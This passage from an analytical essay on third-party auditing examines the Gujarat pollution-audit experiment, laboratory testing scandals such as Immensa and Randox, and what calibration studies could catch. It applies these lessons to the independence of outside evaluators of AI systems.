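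### Which part of the reform worked?

Every plant in the new system got all four parts, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. It doesn't prove that random assignment or central payment works by itself. To test every combination, the researchers would have had to split the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too few plants per group to give clear answers.

The parts probably also depend on one another. An auditor with higher pay but no back-checks could still invent readings. Back-checks would be weaker if plants could keep choosing auditors known for leniency. And an auditor assigned by lottery but paid less than the measurements cost would have good reason to skip them.

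Two findings suggest that accuracy payments and back-checks mattered separately. Pollution reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy payments began, with no similar jump among control plants. Control auditors also became more accurate after a recent back-check. But the researchers didn't randomise the timing of the payments, so something else could have changed at the start of that year.

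Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. The rule then covered every plant, so there was no control group for testing whether it worked as well on a larger scale. The original experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

The results matter for AI because developers also usually choose and pay their outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited. These rules are reasonable, but disclosure alone would have achieved little in Gujarat, where everybody already knew who paid the auditors. The experiment never tested the lottery by itself, so it can't show whether a scheme that copied only the lottery would work. Back-checks would be difficult for a laboratory trial that takes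 months, but an independent panel could easily regrade a random 20% of an evaluator's saved conversations.

### Are scandals a fair sample?

Inquiries are held into laboratories that fail, not ones that work, so five famous failures can't show how often accredited testing fails and may make it look much worse than it is. According to Health Business' *Errors at Wolverhampton testing lab led to incorrect reporting*, the Immensa errors amounted to 0.3% of all the samples Test and Trace handled in those weeks. The HbA1c surveys described earlier are a good example of routine success.

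The bias also works in the other direction, because failures that nobody notices don't get inquiries either. The problems at Randox came to light through a concern about one case, and those at Synlab through one defendant's expert. Some similar problems have probably gone unnoticed.

Gujarat's control group is better evidence about ordinary practice, because the researchers included every eligible plant in the two regions instead of starting from a scandal. But they didn't choose Gujarat at random. The regulator, the auditors and the plants had all told them that the audits were unreliable. The 29-point gap shows how bad a system with formal safeguards can get when the tested party pays, but it isn't an estimate for other industries. The scandals are most useful as a list of failures to check for. To learn how common these failures are, a regulator would need to recheck a random sample of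 work from laboratories that nobody suspects.

### What a better calibration study could have prevented

| Case | Would a better calibration study have prevented the failure? |
|---|---|
| PIP | No. The approved silicone could have passed any test while the factory used another kind. |
| Randox | Probably not, because someone was altering the data that showed whether the tests worked. |
| Immensa | Yes, if officials had repeated it after testing began and included weak positives. |
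| Cannabis | Partly. It could expose laboratories that read high, but sellers could still pick the highest result. |
| Boeing | No. The simulator had already revealed the danger. |
| Gujarat | No. The auditors had adequate methods but often reported false readings. |

Immensa is the clearest case for better calibration. If the laboratory found only one infection in five, it would have had about a 99% chance of missing at least one of three disguised samples from infected people. Some samples would have to come from people with low levels of the virus, because strong positives might still have tested positive under the wrong threshold. The samples would also have to arrive regularly, since a flawless validation a week before the work began did not prevent the errors.

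Disguised samples can also catch some dishonesty, if the laboratory can't recognise them. They might have exposed Randox if the false quality-control data had led to wrong results. But they test only what arrives at the laboratory. Catching PIP required taking implants from a hospital shelf, and catching Boeing required making sure that a worrying result reached the FAA.

In Gujarat, auditors reported that 85% of readings were legal when the true figure was 56%. They used the same technology and standard procedures as the back-checkers, so a calibration study of the equipment would have found no fault, and the misreporting would have continued.
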